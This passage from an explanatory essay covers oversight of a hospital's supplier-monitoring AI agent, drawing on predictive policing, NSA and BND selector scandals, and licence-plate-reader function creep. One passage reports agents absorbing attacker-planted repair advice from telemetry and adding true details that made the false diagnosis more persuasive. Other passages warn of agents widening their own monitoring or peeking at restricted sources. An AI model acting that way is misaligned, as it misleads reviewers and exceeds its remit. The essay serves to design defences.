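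The hospital could test a new source by comparing its claims with outages the hospital recorded itself. This takes time, and the first accurate warning of a problem often appears in only one place, so the agent should be free to report an unconfirmed claim, labelled as such, while it waits to add the source. A patient attacker could still publish accurate information for months before planting something false, so a good record justifies reading a source regularly but not exempting it from later checks.

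### More searching, more findings

An agent can focus on the wrong place even if nobody lies to it. Predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there, is a well-studied example. Police learn about some crimes from residents and discover others on patrol, and what they discover depends on where they go.

Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn starts with one red ball for A and one black ball for B. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends the only patrol to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

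Suppose first that the neighbourhoods are identical and that every patrol discovers a crime. The table shows what happens if the first three draws are red.

| Day | Red balls | Black balls | Chance that the patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The chance of three red draws is ½ × ⅔ × ¾, or 25%. Three black draws are just as likely, so after three days there is a 50% chance that one of two identical neighbourhoods will get 80% of the patrols on average. In the long run the split settles at a value determined by luck, and with this starting urn every split is equally likely.

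Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 30% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to these rates, A would get 60% of them. But with that split, patrols make 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 discoveries a day in A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in B. A therefore gets 69% of the new balls, which raises its share of patrols and, in turn, its share of discoveries. A's share keeps rising towards 100%, and the police eventually almost stop visiting B, even though it has two-thirds as much crime as A.

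As a correction, Ensign and colleagues proposed counting a discovery less often when it comes from a place that already gets more patrols. With two neighbourhoods, the system adds a red ball for a discovery in A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and a black ball for a discovery in B with a probability equal to A's share. If A's share is p, the expected number of new balls a day is 0.3 × p × (1 − p) for red and 0.2 × (1 − p) × p for black. Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so A gets 60% of the new balls on average, whatever its current share.

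| A's current share of patrols | A's share of new balls, original urn | A's share of new balls, corrected urn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 60% |

When A gets 90% of the patrols, the correction makes the system ignore about 84% of discoveries in deciding where to patrol next, although the police can still act on them. Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it.

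PredPol, a well-known system of this kind, adapted its model from earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) passes on the explanation that the model suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere, so a quake gets recorded wherever it happens. The hospital's fixed metrics are like seismographs because the agent collects them for every supplier on every run. The agent's optional web searches are more like police patrols. If it searches one supplier's forums three times as often as another's, it will probably find more complaints there, even if the suppliers are equally bad.

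Some agents are designed to search more where they have already found something. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes security agents that extend their monitoring to related users, machines and network traffic after a suspicious event. This is sensible during an investigation, but the urn problem arises if the extra monitoring continues afterwards and the agent counts the resulting findings as evidence that the monitoring was needed.

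### Does the loop appear in practice?

The urn model is very simple, and researchers disagree about how well it describes real policing. In the simulation of Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), police were spread less evenly between neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered artificial crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and ran an earthquake-style algorithm for 40 days. The algorithm produced biased feedback loops even though no cell was more prone to crime than another. Cleaning the historical data would therefore not have prevented the bias, because the algorithm itself created it.

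The main evidence on the other side is a randomised trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests under predictive and ordinary patrols and concluded that the predictions did not lead to biased arrests. A trial with real police is better evidence about those patrols than any simulation. Chapman and colleagues object that it used only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually report these crimes, so the records depend less on where officers go, and a feedback loop should be weakest for them. The trial also measured who was arrested, whereas the urn model predicts where patrols go, so both results can be right.

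Reports from the public have their own bias. In *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Will Douglas Heaven disputes the claim that training software on victims' reports instead of arrests makes it fairer. Reporting also varies by type of crime. Chapman and colleagues compared police records with a national survey in England and Wales, and estimated that 34% of thefts from vehicles and 19% of bicycle thefts were reported. Help-desk tickets probably have the same problem. Ward staff who have given up on the help desk file few tickets, so their software can look more reliable than it is.

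One criticism of the policing feedback loop is that patrols may prevent crime, which would reduce discoveries in the places that get the most attention and so weaken the loop. This matters less for monitoring, because reading a supplier's forum doesn't prevent an outage.

### Random checks

A common defence is to spend a fixed share of searches at random. Suppose the hospital's agent makes ten optional searches each morning about two suppliers, and finds something useful in 30% of searches about A and 20% of searches about B. As in the original urn, it splits its searches according to all its past findings. If it instead picks the supplier at random for two of the ten, A's share of the searches settles at about 76% rather than rising towards 100%. That is much better, but still well above the 60% justified by the two rates.

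The rest of the bias disappears if the agent compares findings per search instead of total findings. Thirty findings in 100 searches then count the same as three in 10. The random searches are still necessary, because without them the agent could stop searching for B and never learn that B's rate had changed.

If all eight other searches go to A, random checks give B only about one search a day. At that rate, it would take a little over two months before a gap between 30% and 20% was about twice the difference chance usually produces. A large, sudden deterioration at B would show up faster, but random checks are unlikely to catch small changes quickly.

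Ordinary software should choose the random targets. If the model chooses, it may pick targets it already tends to check and report the choice as random. The software needs a list to choose from, which limits what the checks can find. Random searches about suppliers A and B will never discover a third supplier that nobody has listed. Even so, outsiders can't easily predict which page the agent will check, so random checks make it harder for them to hide a problem by drawing attention elsewhere.

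### Reports change what readers ask for

Even an accurate report influences what its readers think about. Communication researchers call this agenda-setting. In the study that established the idea, McCombs and Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign. The correlation between their answers and the emphasis each issue received in the news media that covered the campaign locally was above 0.96.

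A correlation doesn't establish who influenced whom, since editors may have covered the issues that voters already cared about. Experiments with search rankings are stronger evidence that selection can change people's judgement. Epstein and Robertson (2015) randomly assigned undecided voters to search results that favoured different candidates, and found that biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. Many participants didn't notice the bias. Because the experiments measured preferences about candidates, we can't tell from them how much the order of a morning report affects an IT team's priorities.

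The hospital's team has some protection against being steered by the agent because it also talks to suppliers and deals with outages directly. But it may learn about some subjects, such as the suppliers' finances, only from the agent. Suppose the agent happens to find a lot of financial news and opens its report with it for a month. The team starts to ask suppliers about their debts, finds the answers worrying, and tells the agent to watch finances more closely. A person has approved the expansion and nobody has acted in bad faith, but the agent's choice of what to report helped create the demand for it.

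This makes readers' feedback a weaker test of whether the agent is learning, because readers can rate only the reports they receive. If the agent never reports data-protection lawsuits, nobody can tell it that the lawsuits would have been useful.

Such manipulation also makes human approval less reliable. In the telemetry experiments, agents often added true details to the false explanation they had absorbed. One looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in its diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details make a false diagnosis more credible to human reviewers. The agent's proposal should therefore come with the original text that prompted it and the name of whoever wrote that text. In this case, the reviewer would have seen repair advice in a field that visitors can fill in.

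An operator can measure how the order of items in a report affects which ones the team follows up. For a month, software could shuffle the items that the agent rates as equally serious before each report is sent. If the team follows up the top item 60% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time, whatever they contain, position strongly affects what the team attends to. The team could then keep the shuffling or shorten the report. Urgent items should stay at the top throughout.

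### A separate record of what was dropped

To see what the agent omits, the operator needs a record that the agent doesn't write. PostHog's scouts note what they held back, which is useful, but they choose what to note with the same judgement they use to choose what to report. Ordinary software could instead log each item the agent opens, before the model evaluates it, and later mark which items reached the report.

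Keeping the full text of every page would be expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that similar records store identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The hospital's record could give each item's address, date, category and hash. Since suppliers can edit or delete their own pages, the hospital should also keep full copies for a few weeks so that a reviewer can read what the agent saw.

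The team can check a random sample of the dropped items instead of reading the whole list. Suppose 2% of them belonged in the report. If someone reads 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 items, it is 95%. Reading 150 items at five each working day takes about six weeks. The reviewers should not see the agent's reasons for dropping the items, since a persuasive reason could make a mistake look sensible.

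Counts can also expose neglect. If the agent opened 40 items about security flaws in March and reported ten, then opened 40 in April and reported two, the team should find out why, even if everything in the April report was accurate. There may have been fewer serious flaws, or the agent may have reported financial news instead. If the agent opened only eight such items in April, the list of dropped items won't show what it missed, because it never read the rest. Random checks can find some of that material, so the two defences work best together.

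## How intelligence agencies decide what may be watched

Intelligence agencies had to control growing watch lists long before anyone built a monitoring agent. Much of their work depends on selectors, which are identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, that an intelligence system searches for. Adding one takes moments, and a large agency has too many for any senior official to know them all. Declassified American court records and a German inquiry document two cases in which improper selectors got into systems that were supposed to keep them out.

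### From national priorities to a phone number

In the United States, officials first set national priorities, then decide what information to collect about each one, and finally choose individual selectors.

A classified document called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework lists the priorities of US intelligence agencies. According to NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for the agency's own staff, the framework dates from a directive that President Bush signed in February 2003. It contains a matrix that links issues to particular places or organisations, so a priority might be arms smuggling in a named country rather than in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool in US intelligence, because officials use it to decide what to collect and where to spend money.

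The Intelligence Community's Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, contains the rules for running the framework. It assigns responsibility for setting priorities, acting on them and evaluating how well the agencies respond. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, signed a new version in January 2021 that removed the previous version's limits on signals intelligence, which is the interception of communications. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still listed it as the latest version. The president approves the priorities. ExecutiveGov reported that President Biden told a committee of senior national security officials to update them at least every two years and send him the changes.

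A priority is too general to act on, so officials turn it into collection requirements. One requirement might be to find out who supplies a smuggling group, and collection managers decide whether satellites, informants or intercepted calls are likely to provide that information.

Analysts then choose the selectors. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, directing a system to collect on a selector is called tasking. Most tasking has taken place under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order. In a sworn statement included in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that staff could task a number only if, in their professional judgement, it was likely to produce information of foreign intelligence value. Staff did not need a judge's approval for each number,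 although stricter rules applied to Americans and to some programmes.

| Level | What people decide | Who approves it | Equivalent for the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| National priority | Which issues matter, and where | The president | Early warning of trouble with suppliers' software |
| Collection requirement | What information is missing, and how to get it | Officials who manage collection | Categories and metrics |
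| Selector | Which phone number or address to search for | An analyst, with extra checks in some programmes | A particular source or search term |

A priority can stay the same for years while analysts add thousands of selectors under it. Someone who read only the matrix would therefore know the purpose of the surveillance but not whose calls NSA was examining.

### The NSA alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government surveillance requests in secret, allowed the NSA to collect call records in bulk from US phone companies. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Nearly all of them concerned people nobody was investigating. The court's *Order* (2009) later noted that this would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. The court had approved the collection because the government said the records were vital for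 finding terrorists and promised to restrict their use.

The main restriction was on which numbers NSA could use to start a search of the records. The agency needed "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order, and an official had to be able to state the facts behind that suspicion. If the number was American, NSA's lawyers also had to confirm that the suspicion didn't rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.

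The choice of starting number mattered because each search spread widely. In a method called contact chaining, software found every number in contact with the first one, then those numbers' contacts, then the contacts of that second group. If each number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 numbers, or 65,640.

The NSA already had an alert list of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. After the court's decision, it rebuilt the list and began comparing it with the new phone records that arrived each day. The process had four steps.

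1. Software looked for contacts between a foreign number and an American one, where at least one of the two was on the list.
2. If the listed number had met the court's standard, the software could start contact chaining automatically.
3. If it hadn't, the software alerted a coordinator, who considered whether the number met the standard.
4. If the coordinator approved the number, analysts could use it for chaining.

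NSA did apply the court's test, but only after using the number to search the incoming records, which the court's orders prohibited.

The list was so large because it drew on two databases that NSA maintained for other work. One held numbers of current interest to counterterrorism staff, and the other managed the numbers NSA was tasking under its general authority. An analyst who added a number to one of these databases for a legitimate reason could also, in effect, add it to the search of Americans' phone records. When NSA set out to rebuild the list in May 2006, the existing collections held about 12,000 numbers. By January 15, 2009, the list had 17,835, of which 1,935, or 11%, had met the court's standard. NSA's internal review, NSA (2009), gives matching figures.

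The agency's defence depended on the phrase "archived data". The court had restricted access to the archived data, and NSA staff normally used that term for records already stored in the analysts' database, so they believed the rule didn't apply to incoming records. The judge wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". NSA decided when to store the records, so under its reading it could also decide when the rule applied.

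NSA checked the 275 reports it had sent to other agencies and found none that used an unapproved number as the starting point for chaining. The alerts went only to NSA's own counterterrorism staff. At first the software hid the American number in each alert, but in January 2008 NSA began to show it so that analysts could use what they knew about their targets to decide which alerts to examine first. That was a reasonable way to save analysts' time, but it also gave them more information from a search that the court had never allowed.

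### Why nobody noticed

Nobody at NSA understood the whole system, according to Alexander. Some people knew how the list worked and others knew what the court required, but the agency never combined what they knew.

NSA's lawyers approved written procedures for the list on May 25, 2006, the day after the court's first order. The procedures didn't plainly state that the list included unapproved numbers, although a careful reader could have worked it out. In August a managing attorney drafted the agency's first report to the court and wrongly wrote that every number on the list had met the standard. The attorney emailed the draft to colleagues and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operational side thought the description was legally correct because chaining started only from approved numbers. NSA sent the report to the court with the error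 and repeated it in every later report until December 2008.

NSA also gave the court the wrong totals. It said that the alert list held 3,980 numbers in August 2006 and 27,090 in November 2008, but these figures came from a different list, the "station table", which recorded every number that staff had assessed. So the court believed that the alert list held 27,090 numbers and that all had met the court's standard, when it held about 18,000 and most had not.

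In response to the court's questions, the government named eleven people at NSA who knew or may have known that the list contained unapproved numbers. Five of them were on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports, though Alexander pointed out that they may not have read them. The Department of Justice argued that nobody had set out to deceive the court. I find that plausible, because people trying to hide the practice probably wouldn't have sent the written procedures to the legal office.

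The programme also had plenty of oversight. In April 2006 the inspector general's office suggested describing the alert process in the court order, but the agency did not do so. In September the office judged the programme's controls adequate. Its auditors looked mainly at searches of the stored records, partly because operational staff had told them that all the numbers on the alert list had met the standard. NSA held monthly compliance meetings until January 2008, then cancelled them as unnecessary. Justice Department officials attended at least eight oversight sessions without anyone raising the problem. They discovered it on January 9, 2009, when they asked during a briefing how the list worked.

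A much smaller check, of two random entries in the station table, would almost certainly have found the problem. If 11% of the numbers were approved, the chance that both entries would be approved was about 1%. The inspector general's office had sensibly recommended comparing approved numbers with the log of numbers that analysts searched for, but this would have exposed the alert list only if the log had recorded the automatic comparisons as searches.

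### What the court ordered

When the court issued its order on March 2, 2009, it already knew of other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had used 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers to search the phone records without realising which records they were searching. NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately choose to open these records. That winter, two analysts then searched the records using another 280 unapproved numbers. A separate tool had been checking unapproved numbers against the records since 2006. It combined the results with results from other databases, so its users couldn't tell where the information came from.

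The judge concluded that the restrictions had been broken so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He allowed NSA to keep collecting the records, because the government maintained that they were vital to national security, but he stopped the agency's analysts from searching them freely. The government now had to ask the court to approve each search, identifying the number and giving the facts behind the suspicion.

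An exception allowed NSA to search first when there was an imminent threat to human life, but it had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day. The notice had to give the number, the facts that justified the suspicion and the nature of the threat.

The court also required the government to finish a review of the entire system, show that its technical fixes had been tested, and explain why the programme was worth continuing. The government had cited three preliminary FBI investigations that began with tips from the phone records. The judge didn't find this persuasive, because opening an investigation doesn't show that investigators found anything.

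He had good reason to ask for tests. When NSA first tried to repair the alert list, it accidentally loaded the approved part of the station table, which contained about 27,000 numbers. About 600 of them were American numbers that had never received the required legal review. Forty-six of those produced alerts before NSA shut the process down on January 24.

The full review examined 248 parts of the system against 93 requirements and found nine new areas of concern. NSA had never audited one database of phone records because its compliance office didn't know the database existed. Analysts had treated approval of one selector as approval of other selectors linked to it, without assessing each one. About 200 people at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could see search results through a shared database. NSA had disabled the button that led to it in summer 2008, but the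 old web address worked until June 2009.

After the review, Judge Walton found in November 2009 that the NSA's latest compliance reports still lacked enough detail, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### Selectors from a partner

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, ran a listening station with the NSA at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. The NSA supplied selectors in bulk, and the BND used filters to remove those whose use would break German law or harm German interests before loading the rest into its own systems.

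Some of this filtering is easy. Software can recognise a German country code or an email address ending in ".de". But an address at an international email provider doesn't show whether its owner is an arms dealer, a French official or a German living abroad. To find out, someone needs to know who the target is and why the partner wants to watch them. A filter that checks only the selector's format will miss many of the worst cases.

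Over the years, the BND built up a list of selectors that it had rejected. According to Will, in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, it removed some before activation and others only afterwards. The initial checks had therefore failed to stop the second group.

A parliamentary committee asked to see the list, but the government refused and appointed Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, to examine it instead. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later upheld the refusal, partly because international agreements meant Germany couldn't decide alone to disclose the list. Graulich completed his report in October 2015. The rejection list contained 39,082 selectors, 2,918 for telephone calls and 36,164 for internet traffic. The BND's software had caught some of them, and staff had removed others by hand because they were politically sensitive.

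This number includes only the selectors that somebody caught, so it doesn't show how many improper ones remained in use. A longer rejection list could mean that the NSA had sent more bad selectors or that the BND had become better at finding them.

The BND's own selectors were also a problem. The parliamentary panel that oversees German intelligence, the PKGr, reported that in October 2015 officials admitted to using BND selectors connected with EU and NATO countries. They said the service had since deactivated most of them. Better filters on the NSA's selectors would not have caught these, because the BND had chosen them itself.

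### The rules since then

Germany passed a law in 2016 that regulated how the BND, its foreign intelligence service, monitored foreigners abroad and restricted the targeting of EU institutions and governments. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled the law unconstitutional because the German state must respect the privacy of communications even when it monitors foreigners abroad. The court also required the BND to check a partner agency's search terms carefully before running them. Parliament responded in 2021 with a new law that created the Independent Control Council, an oversight body with court-like powers.

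On November 13, 2026 the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted to change the rules again, passing a broad reform that gives the intelligence services new powers, such as shutting down the servers of state-backed hackers. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the timing was partly due to a year-end Constitutional Court deadline for new rules on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries. The government also wants to depend less on foreign services, whose tips have prevented several planned attacks in Germany. That dependence helps explain why a service might accept a partner's selectors without asking many questions.

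The government says the reform strengthens oversight by transferring it to the Independent Control Council (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). Clara Bünger of the opposition party Die Linke argued in the debate that the reform would weaken oversight while giving the domestic intelligence service powers that belong to the police. How well the council checks individual selectors will depend on its staff and access as much as on its legal mandate.

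The US Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. The new law required the court to approve specific selectors before the government could obtain the related call records from phone companies. This made the court's emergency measure of 2009 the normal rule, though only for call records.

The main American programme for collecting foreigners' communications from US companies works differently. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the court approves general categories and procedures, usually once a year, and intelligence staff choose the individual selectors. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Supporters consider the law vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies.

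Section 702 was about to expire in June 2026 because attempts to extend it temporarily had failed, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted that people disagreed about what a lapse would mean. In earlier disputes, the government had argued that a yearly court approval remains valid after the law expires. Collection under Executive Order 12333 doesn't depend on Section 702. In October 2022 President Biden ordered that signals intelligence be necessary for, and proportionate to, an approved intelligence priority, which requires at least some connection between selectors and approved priorities.

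### The cost of approving each selector

Approving every selector in advance takes time. If an official had needed 15 minutes for each of the 15,900 unapproved numbers on the alert list, the job would have taken almost 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Much of that time would have gone to numbers that never appeared in the phone records. NSA's method avoided this because staff had to assess only the numbers that produced a match.

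Speed can also matter for a single phone number. Alexander argued that terrorists regularly change phones, and that a call between a known suspect and someone in the United States could be a sign of an imminent attack. He cited agencies' failure to share information about contact between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and one of the September 11 hijackers in San Diego. That case is a good reason to take such contacts seriously, but it is weaker evidence against prior approval, because the agencies already had information about the contact.

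NSA planned one exception for speed. It was changing its software to reject unapproved numbers, but a few employees would be able to override the block temporarily. They would do so only when a coordinator had already decided that a number met the standard but the official list had not yet been updated.

Tight limits on access can also keep information from analysts who could use it. Only 20 analysts could search the full phone records, while more than a thousand worked on counterterrorism. NSA argued that it needed to share the results more widely because the other analysts knew more about particular targets. The court allowed this sharing within the agency, on condition that every recipient had suitable training.

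I think the agencies are right that a judge or senior official can't sensibly approve every selector in advance. But that doesn't excuse the alert list. NSA could have asked the court to let it make daily comparisons with unapproved numbers and explained why this would save time. The court might have agreed, perhaps with limits on who saw the matches. Instead, NSA adopted the faster method under its own reading of the order and then described the method falsely to the court.

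### What carries over to a monitoring agent

The alert list shows that permission to use a search term depends on where you search for it. Analysts could legitimately track most of those 17,835 numbers in foreign communications, but that didn't entitle them to look for the same numbers in Americans' phone records. The hospital's agent may search for a supplier's name in security bulletins. If it runs the same search on patients' messages, it has expanded its remit even though its search terms haven't changed.

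A preliminary look also counts as access. The NSA treated the first comparison as a way to decide which numbers deserved a proper search, but it had to search the records to make that comparison. An agent can easily do the same by reading a restricted source to find out whether it is worth adding. The team should decide whether to add a source from a description of it or a sample that the agent already has permission to read.

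Each addition also needs a recorded reason that someone else can check. "Useful for monitoring outages" would justify almost any addition. A better entry for the hospital would be: "Added the hosting company's status page on May 4 because three suppliers moved their outage notices there; approved for outages only." A reviewer can check whether the suppliers really moved their notices, and can remove the page if they move them again. A list of sources from a software vendor or another hospital needs reasons too. Without them, the team can filter out obviously unsuitable entries but can't tell whether the rest belong in its agent's remit.

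The hospital's agent currently needs less control than an intelligence agency. The NSA and the BND can secretly monitor people who have no chance to object, and the information may lead to an arrest or a military strike. An unnecessary software bulletin mostly wastes a few minutes of the IT team's time, so requiring anything like a court order for it would be excessive. The case for strict approval becomes much stronger if the agent starts to monitor employees or patients.

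The agencies' failures also arose in huge organisations where one office wrote the rules, another built the software and a third reported to the court. Four people who run one agent can read its whole list of sources in an afternoon. But they have no inspector general or outside judge to question them, and their agent can add sources overnight without any analyst choosing them.

As a safeguard, the hospital can show its agent's list of sources to the suppliers' account managers, the privacy officer and the staff whose tickets the agent reads, any of whom might spot an entry that doesn't belong. NSA couldn't publish its alert list without warning its targets, so almost nobody outside the agency could notice that the official description was wrong.

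## What automated surveillance shows about widening use

An agent's remit can stay as the operator wrote it while people find new uses for the data the agent collects. Researchers call this function creep, the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in a data-processing system's proper purpose. In other words, each step looks like a small extension of existing use, but the system ends up doing a different kind of job without the debate that such a change deserves.

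Mission drift comes from additions to what the agent does, whereas function creep can happen without any change to the software. It helps to ask what exactly is new:

- **Data:** the hospital's agent starts to read the social-media pages of suppliers' employees.
- **Purpose:** the agent reads the same help-desk tickets as before, but now uses them to rate individual engineers.
- **Users:** the finance department starts to receive the morning report and uses it to negotiate prices.
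- **Inferences:** the agent concludes from an engineer's slow replies that she is ill, although nobody wrote that in a ticket.

The use of licence-plate readers in the United States has widened in all of these ways, and journalists and campaigners have obtained enough records to trace much of it.

### How a camera matches a plate to a list

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing vehicle, and software converts the plate to text and compares it with a hotlist, a list of vehicles that police are looking for. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, police forces that use cameras from Flock Safety commonly rely on hotlists from the FBI. The FBI divides these by topic, such as stolen vehicles and missing people, and each force chooses its topics from a drop-down menu.

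In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's co-founder Langley (2026) writes that the software also checks which state issued the plate and discards uncertain readings. An officer should confirm the plate by eye before stopping anyone. Langley puts the error rate at fewer than nine per million alerts, but this counts only reported errors.

A correct match can still serve a new purpose. One topic in the menu is "Immigration Violator", a list that only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can edit. It includes plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. If a police force selects this topic, its officers get an alert whenever a listed vehicle passes a camera. Flock told EFF that ICE doesn't get the alert, though the local force may pass it on.

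The police in Sparks, Nevada, publish a web page that lists immigration enforcement as a prohibited use of their cameras, but EFF obtained records showing that the force had the immigration list switched on. Only 13 forces had answered EFF's requests when it published its findings, and some of them had the list switched off, so we can't tell how common this is. But the case shows that a force can add a purpose without new cameras, and that its published policy can be wrong about what the cameras are for.

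### One town's cameras, thousands of searchers

The cameras also store sightings of vehicles that aren't on any list, so police can search them later. Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras (Capelouto, *Flock tightens guardrails*, 2026), and thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share the data (Fortune, 2026). A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars can therefore end up supplying data to police across the country.

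Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits of its camera searches, software that looks for unusual activity, and a public website about the cameras. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, points out that none of this covers the outside agencies that search the same cameras.

ICE has benefited from this sharing without being a customer. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used data from the police department in Danville, Illinois, to show that local police were running searches on ICE's behalf. According to Reason, police around the country made more than 4,000 searches for immigration-related reasons between June 2024 and early May 2025, even though Illinois law prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement.

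That figure depends on the reasons officers recorded, so it would miss a search with a vague explanation. It also doesn't show how many searches led to an arrest. Later reporting suggests the practice continued. In August 2026 the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) documented searches that several police forces in New York ran for ICE. Flock refuses to give ICE a contract, but ICE has cooperative agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026).

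People disagree about whether local police should help enforce immigration law. Illinois had settled the question for its own data, but its rule was hard to enforce once thousands of outside agencies could search that data.

Other new uses are more trivial. Ban the Cams' *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026) summarises an EFF analysis that found police had searched plate data to check whether pupils lived in a school's area, vet job applicants and investigate noise complaints. None of these uses would come close to justifying a national camera network. But once the network exists, another search takes almost no effort, so even a weak reason can seem good enough. The same is true of an agent that already reads every help-desk ticket.

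### Stopping misuse and stopping creep

Some officers have used the cameras to stalk people. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches, often by men looking for their wives, girlfriends or exes. In San Jose, California, police said that an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she was. The city fired the officer.

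Flock announced new limits that month. By the end of 2026, every police customer will have to use software that flags abnormal searches, and officers will have to enter a case code for each search except in emergencies. Flock will also automatically suspend a user's access when the activity looks suspicious enough. Towns can choose which offences justify a search by an outside agency, so a town could share its data for missing-person cases but not for immigration cases.

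Langley says that reviews prompted by the flagging software have been linked to the arrests of several officers. This is good evidence that the software can catch stalkers, but I expect it to do much less about function creep. An officer who searches for an ex-girlfriend every night stands out. If a department decides to check where pupils live, its searches may have case codes, a supervisor's approval and a regular pattern, and after a few months the software may treat them as normal. The offence filter is more relevant because it restricts the purpose of searches, although an officer could still enter a false reason.

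How long data is kept also matters. Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police still decide how long to keep data and often too few people audit searches. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, thought one of the changes might be an improvement but that in most of them Flock treated privacy as a public-relations problem.

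Some states have gone further. Missouri's governor ordered police to state a legitimate purpose for each search, audit searches monthly, and delete records after 30 days unless they relate to an active investigation. Wyoming legislators considered a bill requiring records to be deleted within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an investigation or an offence.

The Wyoming proposal would barely affect the original use, because matching a plate to a hotlist takes seconds, but it would remove most of the archive that makes new uses possible. Common Dreams reports ACLU figures of up to 100,000 Flock cameras and more than 20 billion scans a month, or roughly 6,700 per camera per day. At that rate, an average camera would store about 200,000 sightings in 30 days, 47,000 in seven days and 14 in three minutes.

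Deleting records can hinder investigations, because detectives sometimes learn weeks later that a car mattered. Flock says its technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year, but we don't know how many of them the police would have solved without it. Flock also says that more than 90% of searches without a full plate number take place within a week, so a seven-day limit would keep most of that benefit. The hospital could make a similar estimate by checking how old the pages in its agent's archive are when someone needs them.

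### Patterns nobody listed

A hotlist contains only vehicles that somebody has decided to look for, but the US Border Patrol also uses software that picks out unlisted vehicles. Tau and Burke (2025) investigated the programme for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, using interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records.

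Border Patrol collects license plate sightings from its own cameras and other networks, and software flags vehicles with unusual movements. Agents review the flagged vehicles and may ask local police to stop them. The officer then finds another reason for the stop, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener. The agency wrote its own criteria for suspicion, and agents have stopped people for driving on back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke couldn't determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

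In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove home. At Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies stopped him, held him by the road for more than an hour and found nothing. Schott is suing. In February 2025 police stopped a delivery driver after a similar tip and arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in customers' cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, but his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000.

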